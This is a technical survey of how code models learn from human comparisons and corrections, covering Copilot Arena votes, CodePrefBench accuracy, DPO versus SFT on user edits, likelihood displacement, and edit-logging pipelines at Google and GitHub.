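Published human comparisons of code range from a quick keypress to several minutes of study. Copilot Arena, an extension for Visual Studio Code, is at the quick end. It shows two completions from different models, one above the other, and the user presses tab to accept the top one, presses shift and tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, randomised the order and waited for both completions before showing either. In three months they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, about seven per user, with a median time to vote of seven seconds. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so most displays produced no vote. It later added instructed edits, where the user highlights some code, describes a change and chooses between two proposed versions.

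These votes come from real work, but seven seconds is rarely enough to test the code. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged correctness without running the code, so their platform runs both programs and shows the results. Users can click through the resulting web page or game and edit the code before voting. From over 14,000 conversations, the researchers kept 4,731 votes that followed at least two turns and an execution. Most of the language models they later asked to predict those votes did better with the execution results. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 56.7% to 62.3%, for instance, though one model, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

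*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of how accurately developers compare code. Its benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,364 pairs, of which 1,219 have an independent answer: 660 on correctness, from tests; 352 on efficiency, from counts of processor instructions; and 207 on security, from a static analyser (a program that looks for known weaknesses without running the code). The remaining 145 record developers' general preference. Eighteen developers labelled the pairs, three to a pair, and the majority vote scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security.

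Those scores give half credit when the developers saw no difference. Removing the half credit gives a clearer picture:

| Property | Better program | Undecided | Worse program | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 0.51 |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 0.21 |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.3% | 0.12 |

The last column is based on three assumptions: the two programs were equally likely to be better, all decided pairs are equally hard, and an undecided answer provides no information.

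The security score is low almost entirely because the developers left pairs undecided. When they chose, they were right about 87% of the time. On efficiency, they chose the slower program in a fifth of all pairs, although they had rated their confidence as high or very high. The efficiency errors are worse for training, because the people training a model can discard undecided pairs but can't tell which of the remaining pairs are mislabeled.

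Each label took 7.8 minutes on average, and labels for efficiency and security averaged about 9 minutes. Three labels per pair take 23.4 person-minutes, which costs $6.10 at California's minimum wage. A single careful comparison takes less than a third of the 27 minutes that Angelica Chen and colleagues report for a critique plus a fix, but nearly 70 times as long as a vote in Copilot Arena.

Liu and colleagues' correctness pairs may also be easier to judge than pairs a code model would generate. Each pair contains a human-written solution and a program that failed tests, so one side is always right. To measure general preference, they sampled eight solutions to each task from one model and chose the two that differed most in text. Only 145 of the 309 tasks produced a pair on which the three annotators' preferences did not conflict.

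### Other developers and model judges often disagree with the user

Matters of taste in code have no independent right answer, so researchers measure how often people agree. Mittal and colleagues compared the annotators' majority choice with the original user's choice on 30 examples from each of their settings. The two choices matched on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of instructed edits. The last figure is 20 out of 30, and choosing at random would match the user at least that often about one time in twenty. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the user knew things about the project that the annotators didn't.

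Language models predicted users' choices less well. In a test of 13 automated judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the best were reportedly 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two programs swapped places. Overall accuracy, which gives no credit for verdicts that changed with the order, peaked at 60.8% for completions, 57.6% for chat and 47.0% for edits. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants to replace human comparisons with a model's verdicts should first check those verdicts against a sample of human ones.

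In chat, the judges also favoured longer explanations of the code, while people preferred shorter ones. For completions and edits, the judges gave too little weight to explicit, clear code. In one completion task, the user chose a program that wrote out the first result before starting its loop, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose a more compact version.

Mittal and colleagues kept only the Copilot Arena votes in which the user accepted the bottom completion, because someone who accepts the top one may never have looked at the alternative. Training a reward model on the unfiltered votes would treat top and bottom acceptances alike as deliberate choices.

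### Results with few comparisons

Reward models for code normally train on far more than a few hundred pairs. *ACECODER* (2025) used about 300,000, built by sampling 16 programs for each of 46,618 programming questions and running tests on them. Liu and colleagues trained their CodeFavor models, which read two programs and pick one, on about 62,000 synthetic pairs derived from code commits and model-written critiques. After this training, a 12-billion-parameter CodeFavor model still picked the correct program in only 58.0% of CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, up from 51.4% before. In the earlier calculation, a $q$ of 58% raised best-of-2 from 30% to 33%.

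It is hard to find published curves showing how a code model improves as the number of human comparisons grows from tens to hundreds. The closest result is for web page code, which people judged by how the pages looked. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 professional designers spent 10.5 minutes with each of four feedback tools and produced 1,063 comparisons, 181 sets of comments attached to regions drawn on the page, 152 sets of plain comments and 64 direct revisions.

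The researchers turned each form into preference pairs, using a language model to apply the comments, and trained a reward model that scores screenshots. They then generated 32 pages with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B for each of about 11,600 descriptions, paired the highest-scoring page with a random one, and trained on those pairs with ORPO, another method that learns from preferred and rejected outputs.

Training on the 1,063 comparisons made the code model slightly worse, likely because the comparisons were noisy. When members of the research team judged some of the same pairs, they agreed with the designers only 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Designers made 4.8 comparisons a minute, but collecting more labels at that level of agreement would add very little. The 181 sets of region comments produced the best model, and the reward model trained on them also improved two other code models.

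This result is stronger evidence against quick comparisons between similar outputs than against comparisons in general. An automatic scorer had already removed the worst pages, so the designers were often choosing between designs of similar quality. In addition to the human labels, the training used an existing scorer of page designs. The reward model started from this scorer and was also trained on extra pairs that the scorer had labelled. Training with the scorer alone already improved the code model. The final evaluation is small, with 405 judgements spread over six models, or about 27 for each pairing. The six researchers who made these judgements had also measured the agreement, so their own taste influenced both results.

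We can use CodePrefBench to estimate the information and developer time involved in comparing functional code. Two hundred correctness pairs of that quality, with three labels each, would provide about 100 bits of information and take 68 hours of developer time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests holding out 50 to 200 examples to evaluate the reward model, which could use half the comparison budget or more. With 50 held-out pairs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the evaluation would barely distinguish a reward model with 60% accuracy from one that guesses.

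### When comparisons are worth collecting

The main argument for comparisons is that the annotator doesn't have to know how to write the fix. For example, someone may notice that one web page responds faster than another without being able to repair the slower one. Rafailov and colleagues note more generally that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The security results show a limit to this, since the developers mostly couldn't tell a safe program from a vulnerable one.

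Comparisons can also capture preferences that tests miss. *Learning from Preferences*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends pairwise feedback for tasks without a simple correctness criterion that a computer can check. Where good tests exist, as in *ACECODER*, they can label hundreds of thousands of pairs without taking any of annotators' time. Human comparisons are more useful for choosing between programs that pass, based on which is clearer or fits better with the surrounding code.

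Finally, both programs can come from the code model that is about to be trained. The rejected program is then a mistake the model makes, and the preferred one is something it can already write, so training only has to shift probability from the first to the second. Most developers can't get such pairs from Copilot Arena's votes, because its completions come from ten models that are not necessarily their own. Sampling from the model also limits what it can learn from comparisons. Wu and colleagues point out that the outputs people want often lie outside what the model tends to produce, and that ranking its samples can't introduce them. If a code model filters out negative numbers once in 700 attempts, an annotator could compare hundreds of its programs without seeing a correct one.

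## Training on corrected code

A person editing a program can produce code that the model would almost never have written, which comparisons between the model's own samples can't supply. Keeping both the original and the edited version gives the developer three training signals. The edited program is an example to imitate, the two versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing indicates how unsatisfactory the original was. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on each of these signals and tests imitation and preference training with simulated users.

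### Three objectives from one edit

Let $t$ be the prompt, $y$ the program the model wrote and $y'$ the person's version. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses its usual loss with $y'$ as the target for $t$, and doesn't use $y$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses its usual loss, with $y'$ as the preferred program and $y$ as the rejected one. For DPO, $y'$ has to be better than $y$ but doesn't have to be good.

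The third method starts from the edit distance $c_i = \Delta(y_i, y'_i)$, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. Given $n$ edits, a cost model $f$ learns to predict this number from the prompt and the original program by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(t_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the code model to write programs with a low predicted cost, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because $f$ can be badly wrong about unfamiliar programs, Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version that uses the highest cost compatible with the data. They consider that cost impractical to compute in general, and they didn't run this method.

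Edit distance is a questionable measure of code quality. Suppose the model had written the filter in `sum_three_smallest_nums` as `x >= 0`. Correcting it to `x > 0` changes one token, but renaming `lst` throughout the function changes five. A model trained to reduce edit distance would be rewarded more for choosing the right name than for avoiding the bug, and it would not be penalized for bugs that nobody notices.

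The three methods also treat unedited programs differently. If a person accepts the model's code unchanged, $y' = y$. SFT trains the model to write that program again, and the cost model records a cost of zero. In DPO the two log ratios are identical, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the acceptance. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes more generally that DPO lacks a learning signal when the preferred and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution.

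### What the theory assumes about editors

Let $q(y' \mid t, y)$ be the probability that a user turns program $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model, which minimises expected edit cost plus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Misra and colleagues assume that users obey a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid t, y)}{q(y \mid t, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid t)}{\pi^*(y \mid t)}.$$

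If the ideal model is 20 times as likely to write the fixed function as the faulty one, then users are 20 times as likely to turn the faulty function into the fixed one as to do the reverse. This assumption allows users to make mistakes, as long as they make each mistake less often than the edit that reverses it.

The balance equation justifies using DPO on edits. The usual argument for DPO assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, typically with both programs sampled from a language model, but here a person wrote one of them. Misra and colleagues show that if the equation holds, the direction of an edit still follows a Bradley-Terry model, with expected edit cost in place of negative reward.

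Real developers could easily violate the assumption. If they often add temporary print statements but rarely delete the ones a model wrote, the equation implies that programs with print statements are better.

The second assumption is that, whatever program a user starts from, they have at least some probability $\gamma$ of producing the single best one. Together the assumptions give a contraction lemma. Write $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of programs after users have edited the output of a model $\pi$. Then

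$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \leq (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}}.$$

The distance here is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model writes correct versions of the example function 5% of the time, in the same proportions as an ideal model that writes only correct versions. The distance between them is 0.95. If $\gamma = 0.6$, editing reduces the distance to at most 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. If SFT then reproduced the distribution of edited programs exactly and users edited the new model's output, the distance would fall to at most 0.152. An appendix to the paper shows that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as this procedure is repeated.

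The lemma can be very loose for code, because it counts only the single best program. Suppose a task has 100 equally good solutions, and a developer replaces any faulty program with one of them at random. The edited programs then match the ideal distribution exactly. But $\gamma$ is only 0.01, so the lemma guarantees an improvement of 1%.

### How many edits each method needs

For SFT, Misra and colleagues show that

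$$n \gtrsim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

edits are enough to bring the error down to $\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to $(1-\gamma)\,D$. Here $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $D$ is the average distance between the reference model and the ideal one. The extra term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. SFT learns to write what users leave behind when they stop editing, and if they stop early, more edits of the same kind won't help.

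DPO has no such term. Suppose the best version of the example function filters the list and also leaves the caller's list unsorted. If half the editors make only the first change and half make only the second, SFT teaches the model to write programs with one improvement or the other, while DPO teaches it that each change is better than the original, so the model can combine them.

DPO pays for this with a larger sample:

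$$n \gtrsim \frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\, \sigma'(V)^2\, \epsilon^2}.$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage and is large if the trained model could go badly wrong on programs that the training pairs hardly represent. (The theorem has $C$ to the first power, but the proof in the appendix gives $C^2$.) $V$ limits how far training can shift the model's preferences between programs, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The factor $1/\sigma'(V)^2$ is 16 at $V = 0$ and about 22,600 at $V = 5$. Keeping the model close to the reference keeps both this factor and $C$ small.

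Learning the cost requires

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \bar{C}^2\, d\, \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate cost models, and its eluder dimension $d$ is roughly the number of costs a learner must observe before it can predict the others. $\bar{C}^2$ grows with how much more often the ideal model writes its programs than the reference model does, and is 20 in the 5% example. This method is most efficient when $\bar{C}^2$ is modest and the cost follows a simple rule, such as a linear function of a few features. House style might follow such a rule, but correctness probably doesn't, because a one-token change can break a program.

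These bounds are useful for comparing methods but not for deciding how many edits to collect. Even if training only had to choose among 1,000 candidate models, with a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm would be 9.9, and 200 edits would give an $\epsilon$ of about 0.22, ignoring constants. A real code model has far more possible weight settings.

### Simulated users who edit summaries and emails

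Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on two writing tasks. Llama 3.1 8B either summarized articles or wrote emails based on them, and Qwen3 32B simulated the user, editing each text to fit hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The articles came from four sources, each with its own preferences, and the writing model had to infer which applied. Strong users edited for all of a source's preferences, while weak users edited for a random subset.

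Each training set contained either 20,000 edits of summaries or 10,000 edits of emails. The test had 200 rounds, always with a strong user, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds. The score is the average edit distance divided by the number of tokens in the model's text, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
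|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three models during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT did much better with strong users' edits than with weak users', as the theory suggests. The evidence that DPO handles partial edits better is weaker. DPO's 0.83 on weak users' summaries is lower than SFT's 0.93, but the SFT figure has a spread of ±0.19 across seeds. When Llama 3.3 70B was the test user instead, the two methods scored about the same, 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT.

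DPO beat SFT on emails with both kinds of user, but it did worse than no training on strong users' summaries. The researchers didn't measure coverage, so it isn't clear whether poor coverage caused that failure. They found that models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They cut long repetitions from every method's output before scoring.

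The combined loss adds a weighted SFT term to the DPO loss. It gave by far the best results on summaries, but on weak users' emails it did no better than the model without fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen a poor weight for the SFT term, although they tuned it on 200 held-out edits. A developer with only a few hundred corrections could need most of them for that tuning.

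The last row of the table comes from a method that keeps all three trained models and learns which to use. It tries each model once, then favours the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. The researchers recommend it for its worst-case performance, but its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, practically the same as the combined loss's 0.161. It also needs a user to edit its output during those 200 rounds, so choosing a model uses up corrections.

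This experiment involved no code. The users were language models, their preferences were mostly about style, and the smaller training set was at least 20 times as large as a budget of a few hundred edits would allow. The results give some reason to try combining SFT with DPO, but they don't show how much either would raise a code model's pass@1.

### The gradient from a one-line fix

SFT and DPO treat a small edit differently, as the example function shows. The person inserted `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]` before the sort, so both versions of the body start with `lst` and first differ at the next token, which is `=` in the edited version and `.sort` in the original.

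The table shows the first adjustment each method applies to the model's raw token scores, calculated from the invented probabilities given earlier. The values omit the learning rate and DPO's initial factor of 0.05.

| Token | Probability | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `lst` in the body | 0.5 | +0.50 | 0 |
| `=` | 0.02 | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| `.sort`, as the alternative to `=` | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
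| `[` | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| `x` after the bracket | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Each later token in the inserted line | at least 0.8 | at most +0.20 | at most +0.20 |

DPO doesn't train on the first `lst`, because both programs open with it and their gradients cancel, while SFT does. Where the programs diverge, the two methods do almost the same thing. SFT pushes `.sort` down nearly as hard as DPO does, even though the faulty program isn't in its training data, because probabilities must add up to 1 and `.sort` held most of the total. The rejected program therefore adds little for an insertion like this one.

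After the inserted line, both versions contain `lst.sort()` and the same return statement. DPO raises the probability of that text in the edited program and lowers it in the original. Both effects are tiny if the model was nearly certain of the text in both programs, but they may not cancel in a longer function with less predictable code after the fix. The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the fix when the correction is to the last line, but it can include many unrelated tokens when the correction is early.

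Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, measured this problem in JSON rather than code. They trained models to extract information from medical and scientific writing as JSON records, using preference pairs that differed in only a few labels or links. With ordinary DPO, a noticeable share of the gradient went to punctuation and field names, which they call gradient dilution.

### When DPO makes the edited program less likely

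A worse problem is that the DPO loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to produce either program in a pair. This seems especially likely when the two programs are nearly identical, as they are in most careful bug fixes. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the Smaug project found that accuracy could fall when DPO trained on pairs with a small edit distance.

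A small example shows how this can happen. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by its inner product with a hidden vector representing the text so far. Suppose the model has written `if x`, and the candidates for the next token are `>`, `>=` and `!=`, with vectors (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). Suppose also that all three are equally likely and that a person's edit has replaced `>=` with `>`. If the token vectors stay fixed, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, which is (0, −1).

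A move of that size lowers the score of `>` by 1 and the score of `>=` by 2, and leaves the score of `!=` unchanged. The probability of `>=` falls from 0.33 to 0.09 and that of `>` from 0.33 to 0.24, while the probability of `!=` rises to 0.67. The DPO loss improves because `>` is now 2.7 times as likely as `>=`. But the model will now usually write `x != 0`, which accepts negative numbers and brings back the function's original fault.

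Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, measured at its lowest point in each run. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

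They also derived a score that indicates which pairs are likely to cause displacement. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score means a greater risk that training will lower the probability of the preferred response. The researchers tested this on groups of 512 pairs from general chat datasets, close to the amount of data considered here. The probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance didn't predict the drops, which casts doubt on Smaug's explanation.

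The formula suggests that the score tends to be negative when an edit only adds lines and positive when it only deletes them. With an insertion, $H^+$ is roughly $H^-$ plus the contribution of the new lines, and these vectors mostly point in similar directions. A DPO pair that deletes a redundant check would therefore be riskier than one that inserts a missing check, though nobody appears to have tested this on code edits. The length-normalised version of CHES that Razin and colleagues used for filtering would weaken this difference between insertions and deletions.

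Displacement matters more when few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why several studies found that DPO harmed performance in mathematics and reasoning. The same should apply to code, since probability that shifts away from a correct program is likely to go to a broken one.

The closest evidence from code comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*. They had GPT-4o write programs with tests and then debug the failures. They paired the version that finally passed with an earlier one that failed, which left 59,302 pairs after filtering, none with human edits. In one pair, the only functional difference is that the faulty program divides by the length of the list, instead of the length minus one, to compute a sample variance.

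With ordinary DPO, HumanEval pass@1 fell from 75.6% to 69.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct and from 83.5% to 79.3% for CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. Their MBPP scores rose by 2.0 and 0.5 points, respectively. The drops are consistent with displacement, but pass rates alone can't show that the corrected programs became less likely. The scores before DPO come from public leaderboards, so differences in evaluation may account for part of the change.

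### Keeping the correction likely

The first remedy, DPO-Positive, came from the Smaug project. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as adding a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In Fodeh and colleagues' tests on medical messages, DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO on the main labels for all six models, but only by 0.05 to 1.5 points. Both methods scored below plain SFT for four of the six models.

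Their own method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT loss only on preferred tokens whose probability is below a threshold. On the same labels, it beat SFT by 1.3 to 6.6 points. With a threshold of 0.1, the example function would get the extra loss only on the equals sign, the token the model most needs to learn. However, JSON records have a fixed format, while code often allows many correct alternatives at the same position.

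A simpler remedy is to add SFT on the whole preferred response, as in the combined loss that worked well on summaries. In the `>` and `>=` example, an SFT step after the DPO step would counter the displacement by taking probability back from `!=`. Some of that probability would also return to `>=`, and with those token vectors fixed, `>` can't rise above its original one third. Results also vary in practice. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding an SFT term to DPO roughly halved both reported scores when Llama-3-8B trained on general chat preferences. The preferred response has to be worth imitating, which is probably true of a tested human correction more often than of the better of two chat answers.

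Other methods restrict which tokens enter the preference loss. Jie Wu and colleagues kept every token of the corrected program but only the changed lines of the faulty one. This raised DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score to 76.2% and CodeQwen's to 89.6%. *Focused-DPO* (2025) uses the beginnings and endings that correct and incorrect versions of a program share to find where errors occur, and concentrates the loss there.

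When an edit only inserts lines, masking by changed lines removes the faulty program from the loss completely. This happens with `sum_three_smallest_nums`, where every line of the faulty version also appears in the edited one. The remaining loss is close to SFT on the edited program, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns it. This is probably harmless here, because the rejected program added little.

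Choosing tokens by a general rule looks riskier for code. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a fixed rule that leaves frequent tokens out of the comparison. The equals sign is among the most frequent tokens in Python, so this rule could remove the token where the example's fix begins. *SparsePO* (2024) learns the mask instead. When the researchers trained StarCoder-1B on code, the learned masks were far from sparse, and they concluded that it is hard to identify which tokens make a program run correctly. A human edit at least shows where a person changed the code, though some changes may be a matter of taste.

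Discarding risky pairs works well when a developer has plenty of data. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were usually refusals. DPO reduced the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. But keeping 5% to 15% of 200 human edits would leave between 10 and 30.

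For a small set of edits, it makes more sense to start with SFT and add a preference loss only if it helps. A developer can check for displacement by holding out a few edits and tracking the log probability of their corrected programs during training, which requires no test runs or new labels. If that log probability falls while the DPO loss improves, training is moving probability away from the corrections people wrote.

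## What developers' edits in the editor reveal

The simulated users in Misra and colleagues' experiments, whether strong or weak, edited text only to bring it closer to a fixed set of preferences. Developers at work change generated code for many other reasons. A code editor can log their edits without taking up anyone's time, which makes the edits attractive as corrections, but the log doesn't show which ones corrected something.

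### 53,600 edits to accepted completions

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked what happened to completions after developers accepted them. Their data come from a Visual Studio Code extension (probably Copilot Arena, whose makers are among the authors) that saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second. They started with 4,110 developers who had accepted a completion. They dropped versions saved within 10 seconds of the previous one and used Git to find the changed lines. They also dropped versions that no longer resembled the original completion, unless the developer had deleted it entirely. This left 53,614 before-and-after pairs, three quarters of them in Python, from 1,141 developers.

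The 53,614 pairs represent far fewer separate corrections, because they come from only 5,831 completions, with a median of four saved versions each, and some versions are just unfinished code. The similarity filter may also have removed the most thorough rewrites. When the researchers checked 125 pairs by hand, they found that their software had detected 94.7% of the edits.

GPT-5-mini sorted the saved versions into types that the researchers had developed by hand. Its labels matched those of human raters on 94% of 120 sampled pairs.

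| Type of edit | Share of saved versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving code quality | 14% | Adding a missing closing bracket |
| Customising | 10% | Replacing `output` with `output_list` |
| Removing the completion | 9% | Deleting it or commenting it out |

These types don't distinguish fixing a fault from making other changes. Both adding a missing check for positive numbers and adding a feature the developer thought of later would count as changing functionality. GPT-5-mini was also instructed to choose functionality when a line was ambiguous, which may have inflated the 56%.

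Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. A deletion shows that the developer didn't want the code but doesn't supply a better program, so it could at most teach a model when to suggest nothing.

### Predicting the final version

Liang and colleagues then tested whether models could infer a developer's goal. Each model received the completion, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit, and predicted the final version. They prompted five large models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, with three examples each. They also fine-tuned six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the edits and tested them on developers who were not in the training data.

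The files had no tests, so the researchers measured how closely each prediction resembled the developer's final code. Fine-tuning increased the resemblance, but least for edits that changed functionality. On 15 problems adapted from HumanEval, text similarity (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.32 for customising edits, 0.30 for quality edits and 0.07 for functional edits.

The researchers also graded the models' correctness on those 15 problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.69, and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.53. In 71% of their errors, the large prompted models undid the developer's edit and restored the original completion. The fine-tuned models tended to rely too much on the first edit, and in 26% of their errors they changed nothing after it.

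This is weak evidence for training on logged edits. The small models seem to have learned more about names and formatting than about behaviour, from 23,874 pairs, about a hundred times a budget of 200 corrections. Completing an edit that someone has started is also a different task from writing a correct program, and the study didn't measure pass@1.

### Edits that serve a new goal

Suppose a model writes a correct `sum_three_smallest_nums` and the developer accepts it. Later the project needs the five smallest numbers, so the developer changes `[:3]` to `[:5]`. The log now contains an original and an edited version, just as it would after a bug fix, but the edited version no longer does what the prompt asked.

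SFT would train the model to write `5` in response to a prompt for three numbers. The more accurately the model interprets the prompt, the more this example affects training. If the model gives `5` a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the loss, compared with 3.9 for the equals sign in the real fix. DPO would also train the model toward `5`.

Even a moderate share of such edits destroys most of the information in the preference labels. In an invented example, 60 of 100 logged edits repair a fault and 40 turn a program that was right for its prompt into one that is wrong for it. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, each label is right with probability 0.6 and carries $1 - H(0.6) \approx 0.03$ bit, so all 100 pairs carry about 3 bits.

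Nobody seems to have measured what share of edits correct the model's code rather than develop it further. In Liang and colleagues' data, quality edits came 28 minutes after acceptance on average and changes to functionality came last, as we would expect if many of these edits were further development. Developers triggered 5,134 of the 5,831 completions from code alone, and the rest from a comment in plain language. Without a written task, we often cannot tell whether the original completion was wrong.

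Humans didn't write all of the logged edits. In their examples, Liang and colleagues mark some edits as AI-generated, presumably because the developer accepted another suggestion. A model trained on those edits would learn to imitate whichever model wrote them.

### Code that nobody changed

Conversely, code that a developer leaves unedited can be wrong. A developer who tries the faulty `sum_three_smallest_nums` only on the list in its prompt could easily accept it. SFT on accepted code would then make the model more likely to reproduce the bug. One such example would have little effect because the model already favours `.sort`, but hundreds would entrench the fault. DPO on edits does not use unedited code, but if a team pairs accepted suggestions with dismissed ones, the faulty program can become the preferred one.

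An edited program can also contain bugs that the developer missed. If a developer renames `lst` but doesn't notice that the program wrongly adds negative numbers, the program looks corrected but still has the bug. SFT then trains the model on the whole program, including the bug.

Acceptance also depends heavily on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer or project had a history of higher acceptance. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. A small neural network predicted acceptance with 92.2% accuracy on a balanced dataset, using only the developer's and project's history and the version of the editor. The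 study didn't record whether the accepted code was correct or whether anyone had checked it, but acceptance can't provide much information about the code if it can be predicted this accurately without it.

### How Google recovered desired edits

Transform Code is a tool in Google's internal editor. A developer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and accepts or discards the edit that a language model proposes. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) at Google collected cases where the proposal was unsatisfactory, along with the edit the developer wanted instead.

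The most direct source was a feedback form where unhappy developers could submit their own version. Few did, and after the researchers excluded the examples already used to fine-tune Transform Code's model, 52 were left.

To find more, they looked for developers who had repeated exactly the same instruction for nearly the same lines within 10 minutes, a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction. About 7% of requests were repeats of this kind. The researchers then took the state of the code 30 minutes later as the desired edit. They discarded a case if

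- the code was the same as before the request;
- it matched the tool's proposal, so the developer had presumably been satisfied;
- either change was longer than 10,000 characters;
- the file no longer existed; or
- the developer had only removed code.

These filters left 496 candidates. Two of the researchers read them all and removed those with changes unrelated to the instruction, which left 107. So 78% of the candidates were unusable, even though they had been selected using a sensible signal of dissatisfaction and five automatic filters. Nam and colleagues later dropped requests for documentation or simple renaming, because they couldn't tell why the developer had been unhappy. This brought the combined total from 159 to 105.

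In a few of the remaining examples, Transform Code produced a better edit than the supposedly desired one. Many of the original instructions left out information the model needed. When another language model rewrote the instructions after seeing the desired edits, Transform Code reproduced 43 of the 72 edits, so the code model was often capable of the right edit but hadn't been told what it was. Training it on the original instruction and the desired edit would teach it to guess what the instruction leaves out, such as the type a developer wants for a variable.

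### What GitHub Copilot's developers use instead

Microsoft filters its logged edits before training on them, even though it has far more than most teams. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts a developer's next edits anywhere in the code. They first tried to select training examples by applying fixed rules to recorded outcomes, but the rules let through weak edits, threw out useful ones and didn't improve the results. They then switched to using a language model to judge the quality of each example before it enters the training set.

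Some SFT targets are still recorded edits, but the reinforcement learning that follows mostly uses recorded edits as references. The model writes eight responses to each editing situation. Automatic checks reject responses that, for instance, can't be applied to the file or duplicate neighbouring lines. A language model then scores the rest from 0 to 1 on criteria such as correctness and necessity. It sees the recorded edit as an example of a good answer, so a different edit can also pass. A score of at least 0.8 earns a reward of 1, and anything lower earns 0.

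The training step multiplies the gradient of each response's log probability by its reward minus a baseline computed from the eight responses. If the baseline is their average and six of the eight pass, each passing response gets a weight of +0.25 and each failing one −0.75. Training leaves out situations where nearly all or very few responses pass, because there is little to learn from them.

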